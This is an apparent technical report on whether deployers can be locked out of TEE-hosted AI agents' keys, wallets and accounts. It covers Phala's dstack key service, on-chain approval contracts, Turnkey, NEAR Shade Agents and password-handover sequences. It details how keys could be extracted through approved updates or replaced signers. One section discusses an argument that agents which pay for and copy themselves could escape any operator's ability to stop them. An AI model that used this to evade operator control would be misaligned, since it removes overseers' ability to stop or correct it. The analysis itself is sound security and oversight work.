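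Only the key-provider entry in RTMR3 would reveal this. According to Lit Protocol's *Chain of Trust Reference*, written for a service that runs on Phala Cloud, the entry contains a hash of the KMS's root CA public key. A verifier has to compare that hash with the one for a key service they trust, then check that service's own quote and code. Without the comparison, a valid quote for the agent doesn't show who else knows its keys.

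### How the key service gets its root key

A new KMS has no root key. On its first start, it enters what Phala calls Onboard mode and accepts plain HTTP requests from anyone who can reach it. The operator calls `Onboard.Bootstrap`, and the KMS generates its keys and returns attestation data. The operator registers this data on the blockchain, if the service uses one, and calls `/finish`. The service then restarts with HTTPS and releases keys only to CVMs that pass its checks.

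Someone on the network could replace the unprotected reply with attestation data for a different service. An operator who checks the quote before registering it would notice wrong measurements. Zhou and colleagues' design keeps the first node's quote in the governing contract, so outsiders can repeat the check later. Additional nodes can take part only if they have an entry in that contract and pass the first node's checks.

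The root keys also have to survive a restart of the KMS. In the Google Cloud version, the KMS generates a random disk key inside its CVM and seals it to a virtual TPM, a security device that releases the key only if three measurements match, covering the firmware, the operating system image and the KMS's compose hash. An operator who restarts the machine with modified software therefore can't read the disk. But a virtual TPM is usually part of the cloud provider's own software, so Google might be able to recover the disk key and, from the disk, both root keys. That possibility is hard to reconcile with Phala's threat model, which treats Google as untrusted.

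It is also unclear how well outsiders can check the code of the KMS, the one component that can compute every agent's keys. Zhou and colleagues describe its programs in one place as reproducible builds and in another as built inside a CVM. Phala's *dstack Whitepaper* describes them as built by GitHub Actions, an automated build service. If so, a verifier also has to trust GitHub. zkSecurity left dstack-KMS out of its audit and recommended a separate review.

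### One root key, shares of it, or none

There are several ways to store the secret from which an agent's keys come:

| Arrangement | Where the secret is | What a thief needs | If one machine fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple duplication | Every KMS node has the whole root key | One node | Another node supplies the same keys |
| Threshold shares | Each node has one share | A set number of nodes, t | The rest continue if at least t remain |
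| Local key provider | In the agent's own machine | That machine | The agent's keys are gone |

With simple duplication, the first node generates a random root key and copies it to other nodes after checking their attestation quotes. The copies make the key hard to lose, but each new node is another place to steal it from.

The threshold version uses Shamir's secret sharing, which hides the root key s in a polynomial:

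`f(x) = s + c₁x + … + cₜ₋₁xᵗ⁻¹  (mod p)`

The coefficients are random, p is a large prime, and node i gets the value f(i). Any t of these values determine the polynomial, and therefore s = f(0), but t − 1 values reveal nothing about s. The nodes should never reconstruct s on one machine, even briefly, because that machine would then be as valuable to a thief as a node with a full copy. They can avoid this with multi-party computation (MPC), which lets several machines compute a result without revealing their inputs to one another. Zhou and Yin argue that key derivation is simple enough for MPC to be practical.

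Commenters on Zhou and Yin's first proposal pointed out that the whole application key still ends up in the agent's CVM. Zhou and Yin replied that breaking that CVM exposes only its own key. This limits the damage to the rest of the network but doesn't protect the agent whose CVM is broken.

With the local key provider, each CVM gets its keys from its own hardware, such as a TPM on Google Cloud, instead of from a key service. Where the hardware offers TDX applications no sealing key of their own, an SGX enclave on the same machine can provide one. In *Loose SEAL*, a design on the Flashbots forum, the CVM creates a key pair and puts the public key in a quote. The SGX enclave derives a key for the CVM's measurements and returns it encrypted to that public key. Flashbots' *Gramine Sealing Key Provider* implements this design and also compares platform identifiers to check that the CVM and the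 enclave are on the same machine.

Local keys are attractive for lockout because no outside service can compute the agent's key. But the agent's money is lost if the machine fails permanently, and an update that changes the measurements has much the same effect. Phala recommends local keys for development, testing and single-machine deployments.

Phala's documents conflict on whether the threshold (MPC) version exists. Zhou and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they had developed both simple duplication and the MPC version, and the whitepaper repeats this. Yet Phala's threat model calls the root key "currently a single point of trust", and both the threat model and the glossary describe MPC as planned. The walkthrough also shows complete root keys on the disk of a single KMS.

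The most likely explanation is that the developers have built a threshold version but production doesn't use it. An outsider assessing an agent in 2026 should therefore assume that each KMS node holds a complete root key. Similarly, in September 2024 Phala's older SGX network had 11 key-service nodes, protected by enclaves but not by MPC, for around 39,570 workers. EigenCloud, which offers a comparable hosting service, ran one KMS node for all its applications during its early mainnet phase while it developed a threshold version.

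### What a stolen root key gives away

Whoever obtains the root keys can compute every key that the KMS has issued or will issue. To calculate an agent's wallet key, they also need its app identity, which is public, and a path, which is often in the agent's source code. The calculation takes a fraction of a second, and they can do it for any future agent as soon as its app identity exists. They can do all this without contacting the KMS or making a blockchain transaction, so the first visible sign would probably be money leaving a wallet.

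A stolen root CA key would also expose data encrypted before the theft. A host operator who had kept old encrypted disks could read them, and anyone who had recorded a deployer's encrypted settings could read those.

One way to reduce the damage is to have several root keys. A commenter from Oasis, another network that runs applications in enclaves, described a system with multiple groups of key managers, each with its own policy. The theft of one group's key would not affect the other groups' applications. The system can also divide a key among the nodes in a group.

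Zhou and colleagues describe two kinds of rotation. Share rotation applies only to the threshold version and leaves the root key s unchanged, so agents keep the same keys. The usual method is to add a second random polynomial g with g(0) = 0, so that node i's new share is f(i) + g(i). The polynomial f + g still equals s at zero, but old and new shares can't be combined to recover s. A thief who stole t − 1 shares before the rotation therefore needs t new ones, provided the nodes deleted their old shares.

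Root rotation replaces s itself when somebody may have stolen it. Both roots remain valid during a handover period so that applications can re-encrypt their data. The service then destroys the old root. Zhou and Yin acknowledge that this is hard to automate, because clients have to switch to the new key and an application with a large database may have to interrupt its service to re-encrypt everything.

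Wallets are harder still, because the blockchain accepts the old key indefinitely, even after a rotation. A new root gives the agent a new address, but the money stays at the old one until the agent transfers it. Destroying the service's copy of the old root doesn't stop a thief who has another copy from spending that money. Rotation also starts with a public transaction to the governing contract, so a thief who is watching knows to act quickly. Root rotation protects money that arrives at the new address, but saving the money at the old one depends mostly on the agent moving it before the thief does.

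### Cloud KMS and Onchain KMS

Phala Cloud offers deployers two services, which differ in who decides whether a CVM may have an application's keys.

| | Cloud KMS | Onchain KMS |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves release | Phala's own service | Contracts on Ethereum or Base |
| Source of the app identity | Phala's API | Address of the application's contract |
| How a deployer updates the code | A request to Phala | A blockchain transaction, then a request |
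| Public record of the approval | None | The transaction |
| Cost | Free | Blockchain fees |

Under Cloud KMS, outsiders have to trust Phala to refuse keys to the wrong code. Lit Protocol's *On-Chain KMS* gives this as the reason for choosing an on-chain KMS, since otherwise the hosting company's backend decides which CVMs get keys. The agent's own quote doesn't remove the need for this trust, because it shows what code is running now but not what other code Phala's service has given the same keys to.

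Onchain KMS stores the rules for releasing keys on a blockchain. The keys themselves still come from KMS nodes in enclaves, and a stolen root key would be just as damaging. Phala's *Understanding Onchain KMS* describes a contract for each application, called DstackApp, that lists the compose hashes and machines allowed to receive the application's keys. The contract's owner, initially the deployer, controls both lists. Phala's backend can read the contract but can't change it, so somebody who broke into the backend couldn't approve a malicious version of the agent.

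The KMS also needs accurate blockchain data. The whitepaper describes each node as running a light client, software that checks blockchain data for itself. But Phala's threat model warns that a malicious RPC provider (a company that answers queries about a blockchain) could make the KMS accept code that nobody approved, and it recommends querying several providers. This risk would be much smaller if every node ran a light client, so a verifier should check which setup the service uses.

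A second contract, KmsAuth, applies to every application on the same chain. It lists the approved KMS nodes and dstack operating system images. Whoever controls this list could approve an operating system that copies out the keys of any agent that boots on it, even if the agent's compose hash hasn't changed. Phala says that it operates KmsAuth itself, but Lit Protocol says that a wallet requiring several of Lit's own signers administers both Lit's application contract and Phala's shared one. These accounts can hardly both be right, but anyone can call the contract's `owner()` function to see the owner's address.

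## Who can let new code receive the same keys

A deployer can get an agent's derived keys without stealing a root key or attacking the hardware. They can write a new version of the agent that reveals its keys, then approve that version themselves. The app identity stays the same when the code changes, so the KMS gives the new version the same keys as the old one.

### Recovering a wallet key through an update

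Under Onchain KMS, the owner of an agent's DstackApp contract decides which versions can have its keys. By default, according to Phala, the owner is the deployer's own wallet. Suppose the agent's money is at the address derived from the path `wallet/ethereum`. The deployer could take it as follows:

1. Write a version of the agent that requests the key at `wallet/ethereum` and sends it to the deployer.
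2. Calculate the compose hash of the new manifest.
3. Call `addComposeHash` on the DstackApp contract with that hash, signing with the owner's wallet.
4. Start a CVM with the new manifest under the same app identity.

When the CVM starts, the KMS checks its quote and confirms that the shared KmsAuth contract lists its operating system. The agent's own contract then applies these rules:

```
release keys if  allowedComposeHashes[compose_hash]
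            and  (allowAnyDevice or allowedDeviceIds[device_id])
            and  (not requireTcbUpToDate or patch level is "UpToDate")
```

The version that leaks the keys receives them because it runs in a genuine enclave on an approved machine and the owner has approved its hash. The rules don't cover what the code does with the keys.

They also don't require every CVM with this app identity to run the same version. The deployer could run the leaking version alongside the honest agent, which would keep posting and producing valid attestation quotes.

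An update can also expose data the agent has saved. Zhou and colleagues write that a newly approved version has full access to the application's encrypted data, which could include a password the agent set for its own mailbox. To read that data, the new version would have to replace the agent on its existing disk, because the disk key depends on the instance identity.

Zhou and Yin described a covert form of this attack when they designed the key service. The deployer updates the code to copy out the secrets, then updates it again to remove the evidence. If only the enclave and the key service take part in the update, nobody else can see that it happened. With Cloud KMS, a deployer can still update the code without leaving a public record. Zhou and Yin prevented this by requiring every change in key authorization to start on a blockchain. The deployer can later call `removeComposeHash`, but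 the record of the approval remains.

That record contains only a 32-byte hash. If the deployer hasn't published the manifest behind it, an outsider can't tell a bug fix from a version that steals the keys, and should assume the deployer may have them.

Lit Protocol points out that going back to an earlier version needs no new approval, because the contract keeps old hashes until the owner removes them. This is useful when an update goes wrong, but it also means that a deployer who approved a test version that logs its keys can start it again months after the agent's launch without making a transaction. Removing the test version's hash before launch doesn't help if the version has already run, because the agent still uses the wallet key it logged. A verifier therefore has to check every version the contract has ever approved, including the one registered when the deployer created the contract.

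The way keys are derived could prevent this kind of recovery. *Portrait of a TEE*, a post on the Flashbots forum, notes that if a service derives keys from boot measurements, each combination of image and firmware gets its own keys. If the measurements also covered the agent's code, a version that leaks keys would receive a different key, to an empty wallet. As with local keys, the agent would have to move its money before every update.

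### What else the owner can change

The owner also controls where approved code can run. Phala's *Device Management* defines a machine's `device_id` as the SHA-256 hash of its platform identifier. The owner can add machines one at a time with `addDevice`, or call `setAllowAnyDevice(true)` to accept any host that the KMS already trusts. The owner can also let machines with missing security patches receive keys by turning off `requireTcbUpToDate`. These changes could help a deployer who plans to attack the hardware, although none of them makes an honest agent reveal its keys.

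Replacing the contract's own code is more serious. DstackApp is a proxy, a contract that keeps its address and data while running code stored at another address, and the owner can point it to different code. A deployer could install code that accepts every compose hash, start the leaking version, and then restore the original. The list of approved hashes would stay the same throughout. The owner can permanently prevent this by calling `disableUpgrades()`, and can still approve new versions of the agent afterward.

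### Approving operating systems and key-service nodes

The agent's owner isn't the only party who can open a way to its keys. Whoever owns KmsAuth, which the source code calls DstackKms, approves the operating systems and KMS nodes that every application on that chain depends on. Phala's *Deploy On-chain KMS Smart Contracts* lists the functions reserved for this owner. Two of them bear directly on lockout:

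- `addOsImageHash` approves an operating system, which could be one that copies out agents' keys. The agent's DstackApp contract would raise no objection, because the compose hash would still be an approved one.
- `addKmsAggregatedMr` approves the measurements of a KMS node. If the approved software leaked the root keys after receiving them from another node, its operator could compute the keys of every agent the service supplies.

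A deployer can't normally do either on Phala's shared service, but Phala's guide shows how to set up a separate KMS contract. The wallet that deploys this contract is its first owner. If an agent's deployer sets one up and keeps ownership, they control both contracts, so a verifier needs to find out which KMS contract the agent uses.

### Lit Protocol's two Safes

Lit Protocol has published details of its service on Phala Cloud that show how the two powers work in practice. Each contract is owned by a Safe, a wallet contract that acts only when a set number of signers agree. A Safe controlled by Lit owns the service's DstackApp contract and needs two of its four signers. A Safe controlled by Phala owns the shared KMS contract and needs two of its three.

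(This account is more credible than Lit's other guide, which assigns both contracts to Lit's signers, because it gives the address of Phala's Safe and agrees with Phala.)

Lit Protocol claims that no single party, including any one of its employees, can release new code to the enclave that runs the service. It argues that signers must approve the compose hash and an automated build system must deploy the new version. Without approval, the new version gets no keys, and even with approval it does not run until it is deployed.

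The claim about employees is reasonable if four different people hold the signing keys, although the blockchain shows only four addresses. Requiring two signatures then protects users from one dishonest employee or one stolen key. The claim about a single party is wrong if Lit counts as a party, because Lit can release new code on its own. Lit Protocol describes the Safe as belonging to "Lit signers", and Lit also runs the build system, so two of its signers can approve any code and have the company's system deploy it. Phala's signers don't have to agree, since the new version can use an operating system they have already approved. There is also no delay between approval and release.

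Phala's Safe gives Phala's signers a separate way to reach Lit's keys, and it doesn't limit what Lit can do to its own service. Two of Phala's three signers could approve an operating system that leaks keys and start Lit's approved software on it, using a machine that Phala Cloud already runs. An outsider who wants assurance that Lit's keys won't leak has to trust at least three of Lit's four signers and at least two of Phala's three not to approve leaking code.

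Phala's *On-chain Governance Model* recommends stricter controls than either company has: five to seven signers from at least two organisations, a threshold of at least two thirds, and a delay of 24 to 72 hours. Even with these controls, a deployer who controls four signers in Phala's example of a four-of-six Safe can still act alone. To be locked out, the deployer must control fewer signers than the threshold.

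The signers also have to know what they are approving. Lit's signers are supposed to confirm that the build system made the image from reviewed source code, recompute the compose hash and read the changes since the last version. Phala warns that the Safe interface doesn't make these checks, and that if the hash is mistyped, the signers will approve the wrong code. Phala's guide to multisignature ownership calls the compose hash a Keccak256 hash, but elsewhere Phala defines it as a SHA-256 hash, as Lit does. A signer who used Keccak256 would get a different value and might reject an honest update.

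### How much warning outsiders get

The table compares the possible owners of an agent's DstackApp contract.

| Owner | What the deployer can do | Warning before a new version can get keys |
|---|---|---|
| Deployer's wallet | Approve any version alone | None |
| Multisignature wallet | Approve a version if enough signers agree | Usually none |
| Timelock, with the deployer proposing | Approve any version after a delay | The length of the delay |
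| Nobody | Start versions that already have approval | No further approvals are possible |

The signers of a multisignature wallet usually exchange signatures privately and submit them together, so the public may not see an approval until it takes effect.

A timelock is a contract that holds a transaction in a public queue for a fixed time before anyone can execute it. During the delay, outsiders can look up the proposed compose hash and ask for the source code. If the deployer doesn't provide it, people can stop sending money to the agent. The agent could also watch the queue and move its money. Moving it to another address derived under the same app identity wouldn't protect it, because the new version could derive that address's key too.

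The delay also applies to safety measures, so if an approved version is found to leak keys, the owner has to wait just as long to withdraw approval. Phala's *Governance Operations* treats this as intentional, since a way to skip the delay would also let someone make changes covertly. The delay can be changed only through a transaction that is subject to the current delay.

A timelock and a multisignature wallet work well together if the timelock owns the DstackApp contract and accepts proposals only from the wallet. Phala's deployment guide sets up the KMS contract this way. But *Governance Operations* tells readers to check that the Safe, a multisignature wallet, owns the contracts. A Safe that owns the contract directly can normally approve code immediately, even if a timelock exists elsewhere. The timelock's administrator can also give a new address the right to make proposals. If the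 deployer remains administrator, they can bypass the other signers, though not the delay.

According to Phala's threat model, changes to these contracts require both a multisignature wallet and a timelock. Phala's other pages describe both as optional, and Lit has no timelock, so a verifier can't assume that an agent has either.

Giving up ownership stops the deployer from later approving code that leaks the keys. It doesn't undo earlier approvals, and Phala's signers can still approve a new operating system. Phala says that a firmware or microcode update can change a machine's `device_id`. If the contract accepts only the old identifier, nobody can add the new one, and the agent can't get its keys on that machine again. The deployer can avoid this by setting the contract to accept any device before giving up ownership. Even then, nobody will be able to fix a bug in the agent while keeping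 the same keys.

Phala warns that transferring ownership of the contract to an address that can't sign ends updates forever. A deployer might do this on purpose to prove they are locked out, but recent versions of the contract require the new owner to accept the transfer, so the deployer would remain the owner. The contract's inherited `renounceOwnership()` function sets the owner to the zero address, which outsiders can check much more easily.

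### Reading the owner from the blockchain

A verifier should take the address of the agent's contract, which is also its app identity, from the replayed RTMR3 log. Lit's instructions take it from a web page that the service itself provides, but a dishonest service could give the address of a different contract with a better-looking owner. With the command-line tool `cast`, reading the owner on Base takes one line:

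```
cast call <app_id> "owner()(address)" --rpc-url https://mainnet.base.org
```

The answer is only as reliable as the contract's code. Anyone can register a contract with the KMS, and it doesn't have to be Phala's DstackApp. dmvt (2026), in *IAppAuthBasicManagement*, proposed a fuller list of standard functions so that other developers' contracts would work with dstack's tools. A contract can have all of these functions and still return the zero address from `owner()` while accepting any code its author chooses. The verifier therefore has to identify the code first. OpenZeppelin, which publishes the proxy design, gives the storage location that contains the address of a proxy's current code:

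`0x360894a13ba1a3210667c828492db98dca3e2076cc3735a920a3ca505d382bbc`

If that address contains a known version of DstackApp, these calls show who can approve new code:

| Contract | Call | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| DstackApp | `owner()` | Who can approve versions and machines |
| Owner, if a Safe | `getThreshold()`, `getOwners()` | How many signatures it needs, and from which addresses |
| Owner, if a timelock | `getMinDelay()` | The delay in seconds |
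| DstackApp | `allowedComposeHashes(hash)` | Whether a particular version has approval |
| DstackApp | `allowAnyDevice()`, `requireTcbUpToDate()` | Whether it limits machines and requires current patches |
| KmsAuth | `owner()` | Who can approve operating systems and KMS nodes |
| KmsAuth | `allowedOsImages(hash)` | Whether a particular operating system has approval |

An owner address with no code is usually an ordinary wallet, which one person can control. If the owner is a Safe, the verifier should also look for modules, which are add-on contracts that can act without the usual signatures.

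A verifier can use `allowedComposeHashes` to check only a hash they already have, so it can't reveal a version nobody has mentioned. To find those, they have to check the contract's `ComposeHashAdded` events and the transaction that created the contract. They also have to check the proxy's `Upgraded` events, because a temporary code change could have let in a version that never appeared on the list. Lit suggests matching each approval with a published release and opening the Safe transaction to see who signed it. An approval without a matching release may be the only public sign that the deployer has recovered the keys.

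## Wallets controlled by more than one key

An enclave-held key locks the deployer out only if that key alone controls the money. A single key does control an ordinary blockchain address, which is why Alqithami's *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) compares such a key to a bearer asset, one that belongs to whoever holds it. But many agents use wallets in which a second key can also spend the money or replace the first key. If the deployer holds that second key, they can empty the wallet even if the enclave keeps its own key secret.

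| Arrangement | What controls the money | What the deployer needs to spend it | What the deployer needs to replace the agent's key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted signing service | A key in the provider's enclave | An administrator's credential | The same credential |
| Smart-contract account | The contract's rules | The owner key | The owner key |
| Threshold signing | A key divided among many machines | The right to approve code, and an enclave to run it in | The right to approve code |

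### Hosted signing services

The company Turnkey stores wallet keys for its customers and signs transactions on request. According to AWS, whose Nitro enclaves Turnkey uses, one enclave generates the keys and signs with them, while another authenticates requests and applies the customer's policies. An agent that uses Turnkey never has the key to its wallet. It requests signatures with an API key.

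According to Turnkey's *Stamps*, each request to the enclave must carry a signature over its entire contents, made with a registered API key or passkey. A user can also log in with an email code, a text message or an OAuth provider such as Google, and the login authorises a temporary key to sign the request. If an administrator can log in by email code, anyone who can read their email can probably move the agent's money.

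The administrators are called the root quorum, which Turnkey's *Root quorum* defines as a list of users and the number of them who must approve an action. By default, it contains only the person who created the organisation's account, and one approval is enough. Actions it approves bypass all policies, and only the quorum can change its membership. A deployer who keeps the default setup can therefore spend the agent's money or delete its user with a single credential.

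The deployer can also take the key itself. According to Turnkey's *Export wallets*, the requester creates a key pair and sends the public key in a signed request. The enclave returns the wallet's private key encrypted to that public key, and the requester decrypts it. Private keys can therefore leave the enclave, though only in encrypted form, whereas Turnkey's *End-User Delegated Agent Signing* claims that they never leave.

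Removing the deployer from the root quorum after a wallet is created doesn't secure that wallet, because the deployer may already have exported the key. Turnkey marks exported wallets in the customer's dashboard, but the agent's followers can't see it. It is safer to remove the deployer first and then create a new wallet. The agent also has to replace any API key the deployer generated for it. It can do this because Turnkey lets users change their own credentials by default.

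Somebody still has to be in the root quorum. If it is the agent, no policy can limit its spending, which is why Turnkey's *Agentic Wallets* warns developers never to make an agent a root user. If independent people fill the quorum instead, they can spend the money and export the key.

Turnkey can produce signed proofs that its enclave derived a wallet's address and that its policy engine evaluated a request under the customer's policies. These proofs are useful evidence about Turnkey's own conduct, but they don't show that the deployer is locked out, because Turnkey's design lets a root user bypass the policies. A verifier would also need evidence of who is in the root quorum and whether anyone has exported the key.

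### Smart-contract accounts

A smart-contract account holds money and has its own rules for spending it. The rules can let an enclave key make payments and an owner key revoke or replace the enclave key. The enclave key may be a session key, which the account accepts only for a limited time or for certain transactions. If only the owner can issue session keys, a deployer who owns the account can end the agent's access by letting its key expire. A deployer who gives up ownership may still have an unexpired session key.

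TON's *Agentic wallet contracts* describes a simple wallet of this kind for the TON blockchain. The agent creates a key pair and keeps the private half, called the operator key. The user then deploys a contract that stores the matching public key and the address of the user's ordinary wallet, which becomes the owner. The agent can spend everything in the contract. The owner can withdraw the money, replace the stored key, or deactivate the agent by setting that key to zero.

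Putting the operator key in an enclave would prevent the deployer from signing as the agent, but they could still withdraw everything from their ordinary wallet. They probably can't give up this power either, because TON issues each contract as a "soulbound" token, a kind that normally can't change owners. (TON describes the contracts as an unaudited preview and recommends using them only on its test network.)

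### A valid quote for a replaceable key

Suppose an agent has an account on Ethereum with these rules:

```
signer = address of the enclave's key
owner  = the deployer's wallet

execute(to, value, data):  needs a signature from signer
setSigner(new_address):    needs a transaction from owner
```

The agent's software generates a key pair in a confidential virtual machine, never outputs the private key, and puts a hash of the public key in an attestation quote. A verifier checks the quote and the source code and finds nothing wrong. The account's `signer()` function returns the address that matches the public key.

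The deployer now calls `setSigner` with an address of their own. After that one transaction, the account accepts the deployer's signature and rejects the agent's, so the deployer can transfer all the money. The quote is still valid, and the agent could produce a new one over the same public key, because nothing in the enclave has changed.

The blockchain shows the problem before the deployer does anything. A verifier should make these reads:

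| Read | What it shows |
|---|---|
| `cast code <account>` | Whether the address has a contract's code |
| `signer()` | Whether the account currently accepts the key in the quote |
| `owner()` | Who can replace that key |
| The proxy's code address and administrator, if it is a proxy | Who can rewrite the rules |
| Other signers, session keys, modules and recovery addresses | Who else can spend or change the signer |
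| Events that added or removed any of these | Keys that a current list might omit |

In this example, `owner()` returns the deployer's wallet, which is enough to reject the lockout claim. Function names differ between accounts. As with DstackApp, the verifier has to identify the contract's code before relying on what its functions return.

If the output of `cast code` begins with `0xef0100`, the address is an ordinary one set to run a contract's code. Anyone who holds the address's original private key can still spend the money, whatever the contract's rules are, so a deployer who created the address outside the enclave remains in control.

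The deployer can fix the example by transferring ownership to the enclave's key, which lets the agent replace its own signer. They could instead set the owner to the zero address, but then nobody could replace the key if the agent lost it. If the account required signatures from both the enclave and the deployer, the deployer couldn't steal the money but could block every payment.

A verifier has to check a wallet contract's signer and code each time before relying on the account, unless the contract has no way to change either, in which case one check is enough.

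### Threshold signing with Shade Agents

Shade Agents, a framework for the NEAR blockchain, keeps the lasting key outside the agent's enclave. NEAR announced in *Shade Agents (deprecated)* that it would stop maintaining the framework after 19 April 2026. The code remains open source, but teams still using it have to maintain it themselves.

The agents run on dstack. NEAR's *Terminology* explains that each one generates a new NEAR account key whenever it starts and doesn't use Phala's key service. The money belongs to a contract instead of that account. To make a payment:

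1. The agent sends the contract an attestation with its account's identifier in the report data.
2. The contract compares the attestation with lists of approved measurements and machines, then registers the agent for a limited time.
3. The agent asks the contract for a signature on a transaction.
4. The contract checks that the registration is still valid and passes the request to Chain Signatures, a network of machines that sign together using multi-party computation.

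A crash doesn't lose the money, because the replacement agent can register with a new key. Someone who steals a running agent's key can't use it after the registration expires or the owner removes the agent. The contract can also limit how much money is sent and to whom, which would protect the money even from an attacker who had broken into the enclave.

NEAR's *Agent Contract* gives the contract's owner control over the approved measurements. A deployer who owns the contract can approve a program that pays them, run it in a CVM, register it and request a signature. This takes more steps than replacing a signer on a smart-contract account, but the deployer doesn't need any secret from the honest agent. The owner of a DstackApp contract has much the same power over updates.

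NEAR suggests approving a new version about a week before removing the old one, so that operators have time to switch. The new version can request signatures as soon as it registers, so that week is not a warning period for outsiders.

A verifier should also read the contract's `requires_tee` setting. If it is false, the contract doesn't check for a real enclave and relies on a list of accounts that the owner chooses. NEAR intends this only for development.

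Anyone who holds a full-access key to the contract's own NEAR account can replace the contract's code or request signatures from Chain Signatures directly, whatever `owner_id` contains. Anyone can list the account's public keys to check for one. Even if the deployer has none of these powers, enough Chain Signatures operators acting together could sign without the contract's permission.

### An agent whose operator keeps the key

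Suzuki (2026), in *Internalising the Identity Primitive*, built an agent that leaves its operator in control and argued that this control has a safety benefit. The agent is a very small neural network that runs on the operator's computer and records each step on Solana's test network. The software computes the network's 416 weights from the agent's private key:

`W = HKDF(sk, tag)`

At registration, a zero-knowledge proof shows that the public key and the weights come from the same secret, without revealing that secret. For each later step, the agent must submit a signature and a proof that it used the registered weights, so the operator can't secretly replace the network, even with the private key. When Suzuki tried substituting other weights, the Solana program rejected the step.

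The key doesn't otherwise protect the agent from its operator. It is stored unencrypted on the operator's computer, and Suzuki acknowledges that anyone who copies it can act as the agent. The operator also runs the software that makes the proofs, pays the transaction fees and holds the separate key that signs the agent's inputs. The operator can stop the agent by withholding any of these. The operator gave up one power on 2 August 2026, when Suzuki permanently disabled changes to the Solana programs.

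The prototype gives the agent an account that restricts the operator more than most agent wallets do. The program deducts 10,000 lamports (0.00001 SOL) from the account at every step. It has no withdrawal instruction, and nobody can add one now. The operator can use up the balance by running the agent, but can't take it, even with the agent's key. A contract can therefore keep money from a deployer without keeping the key secret. But the agent can't spend the money on anything else either, and the test network's currency is worthless.

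Suzuki argues that developers could remove the operator's controls one by one, each for a reasonable purpose, by letting an agent earn and spend its own money, keep its key in an enclave or divide it among several machines, get its inputs from an independent committee, and copy itself. Together, these changes would produce an agent that pays for itself and reproduces, and that no single operator can stop. Suzuki calls the present dependencies "load-bearing for safety" and wants a committee to have a way to pause an agent by vote before anyone lets it both spend money and copy itself.

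This is a good argument for keeping some way to stop an agent, but it doesn't show that the operator needs the agent's key. TEE_HEE's team could still switch off the machine during the week when they couldn't get the agent's password. Suzuki lists enclave custody among the changes that would remove the operator's control over making proofs, but an enclave on one machine still stops when the operator cuts the power. The operator loses that control only if the agent can continue on somebody else's machine.

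### The case for keeping an owner in control

Much of the work on agent wallets assumes that a person should be able to overrule the agent. Wang (2026), in *AESP*, proposes that agents be "economically capable but never economically sovereign". The person holds a master key from which the software derives each agent's key. Before a payment is signed, a policy engine makes eight checks, including limits on the amount, recipient, time and total budget. A payment that fails a check goes to the person for approval. The person can also freeze an agent at any time.

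Wang is mainly worried about attackers who take over an agent, for example through prompt injection, in which text the agent reads tricks it into following the attacker's instructions. Blockchain payments are irreversible, so an unauthorised one has to be stopped before the agent signs it. Wang's target of blocking at least 90% of unauthorised transactions is a hypothesis to be tested. The protection also depends on the agent being unable to reach the signing software except through the policy engine.

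Gong (2026) argues in *Agent-to-Agent Finance* that a person or company remains legally responsible for what an agent does with money, so they need to be able to limit the agent. Gong recommends spending caps, approved recipients, time limits and emergency revocation, enforced as close to the wallet as possible so that they still work if the agent misbehaves.

Developers can easily get such limits wrong. Turnkey gives example policies that restrict an agent to one recipient, require human approval above 0.1 ETH and forbid payments above 0.5 ETH. But the first example lets the agent sign any transaction from its wallet. If a developer installed all of them, probably only the 0.5 ETH limit would constrain the agent, because it is the only one written as a prohibition.

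The case for making the deployer an owner who can withdraw the wallet's money in an emergency is strongest when the money is the deployer's own and needs protection from a faulty agent. The case is much weaker when other people have sent money to the agent because they believed the deployer couldn't take it, since the deployer could use an emergency withdrawal to steal from them.

Some of these protections don't require an owner who can spend. A contract can have permanent caps and a fixed list of recipients, and it can let the deployer pause payments without being able to withdraw money or change the signer. A dishonest deployer could still pause the account and demand money to restart it, so the pause should end automatically after a set time. Permanent limits could also leave an agent with no owner stuck under rules that nobody can change. Turnkey lets root users bypass policies because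 an organisation might otherwise adopt rules so strict that it had the same problem.

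## Changing email and social-account passwords from inside the enclave

To hand over an agent's email and social accounts, the deployer first gives the enclave the current passwords. The enclave's software then has to change them through each site's ordinary settings pages. The deployer still knows the old passwords and may try to interfere before the change is complete.

### The takeover sequence

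Nous Research published the sequence that TEE_HEE's software followed. The software runs a headless browser, which is a web browser that a program controls and that needs no screen. It asks the deployer for the mailbox's address and password, then works through these steps:

```
Mailbox
1. Log in with the deployer's password
2. Stop if the mailbox has a recovery option
3. Generate a random password and set it

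X account
4. Log in
5. Generate another random password and set it
6. Change the linked email to the mailbox from step 1
7. Remove the phone number, connected apps and open sessions
```

The software then obtains an OAuth token for posting. Nous Research preferred this to posting through the browser because the interface is cleaner and less likely to trigger X's checks for unusual activity. People receive the new passwords only through the timed release after seven days.

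The mailbox password is changed first because X sends password-reset messages to the mailbox, and anyone can make X send one. In September 2026, many X users received reset emails they hadn't requested. eSecurity Planet's *X Users Are Getting Flooded With Password Reset Emails* explained that an attacker may need only a public username. Malwarebytes' *X Money rollout linked to password-reset attacks* (2026) reported that X had found no successful takeovers. A reset message is useful only to someone who can read it, and the deployer can read the mailbox until step 3.

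If the software changed the X password at 12:00 and the mailbox password at 12:05, the deployer could use the mailbox to reset the X password at 12:01 and link the X account to a different mailbox. Taking over the original mailbox at 12:05 would not give the software back the X account.

Following the steps in the right order still leaves some gaps. A deployer who is still logged in to the mailbox can add a recovery address just after the check in step 2. While the software is working on the mailbox, they can also log in to X and link it to a different mailbox. They could then request a reset between steps 5 and 6 and set their own X password. The last two steps might still succeed in the software's open browser session. To catch this, the software should close any open mailbox sessions, repeat its checks after step 7 and log in to both accounts again with the new passwords.

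Step 2 rules out any mailbox with a backup address or phone number, since the deployer normally controls those. Nous Research chose the provider Cock.li because it lets people open accounts with no recovery option and its password-change page is easy to script. But if the software loses the new password, nobody, including the agent, can get back into the mailbox.

### Marlin's Oyster agent

Marlin, which runs an enclave marketplace called Oyster, has published two versions of a similar system. In the earlier design, *Oyster twitter agent*, the operator opens a mailbox that expires after ten minutes and uses it to create an X account. The operator also applies for access to X's developer portal, where programmers manage API keys. Software in the enclave then resets the X password, logs in to the portal and replaces all the tokens.

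Marlin's *X Account encumbrance with Twitter Agent Service* describes the later version, which uses a mailbox at Tuta instead. The software regenerates the mailbox's recovery phrase and changes its password, then changes the X password. Finally, it logs in to the developer portal, revokes the old API keys and access tokens, and stores new ones in the enclave. The operator starts this last step by calling a web address, `/generate_access_keys`, which doesn't return the keys.

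Without the token step, a deployer who had saved an old token might be able to keep posting after losing the password. But unlike Nous Research's list of steps, Marlin's doesn't include removing a phone number, disconnecting other apps or closing open sessions on X.

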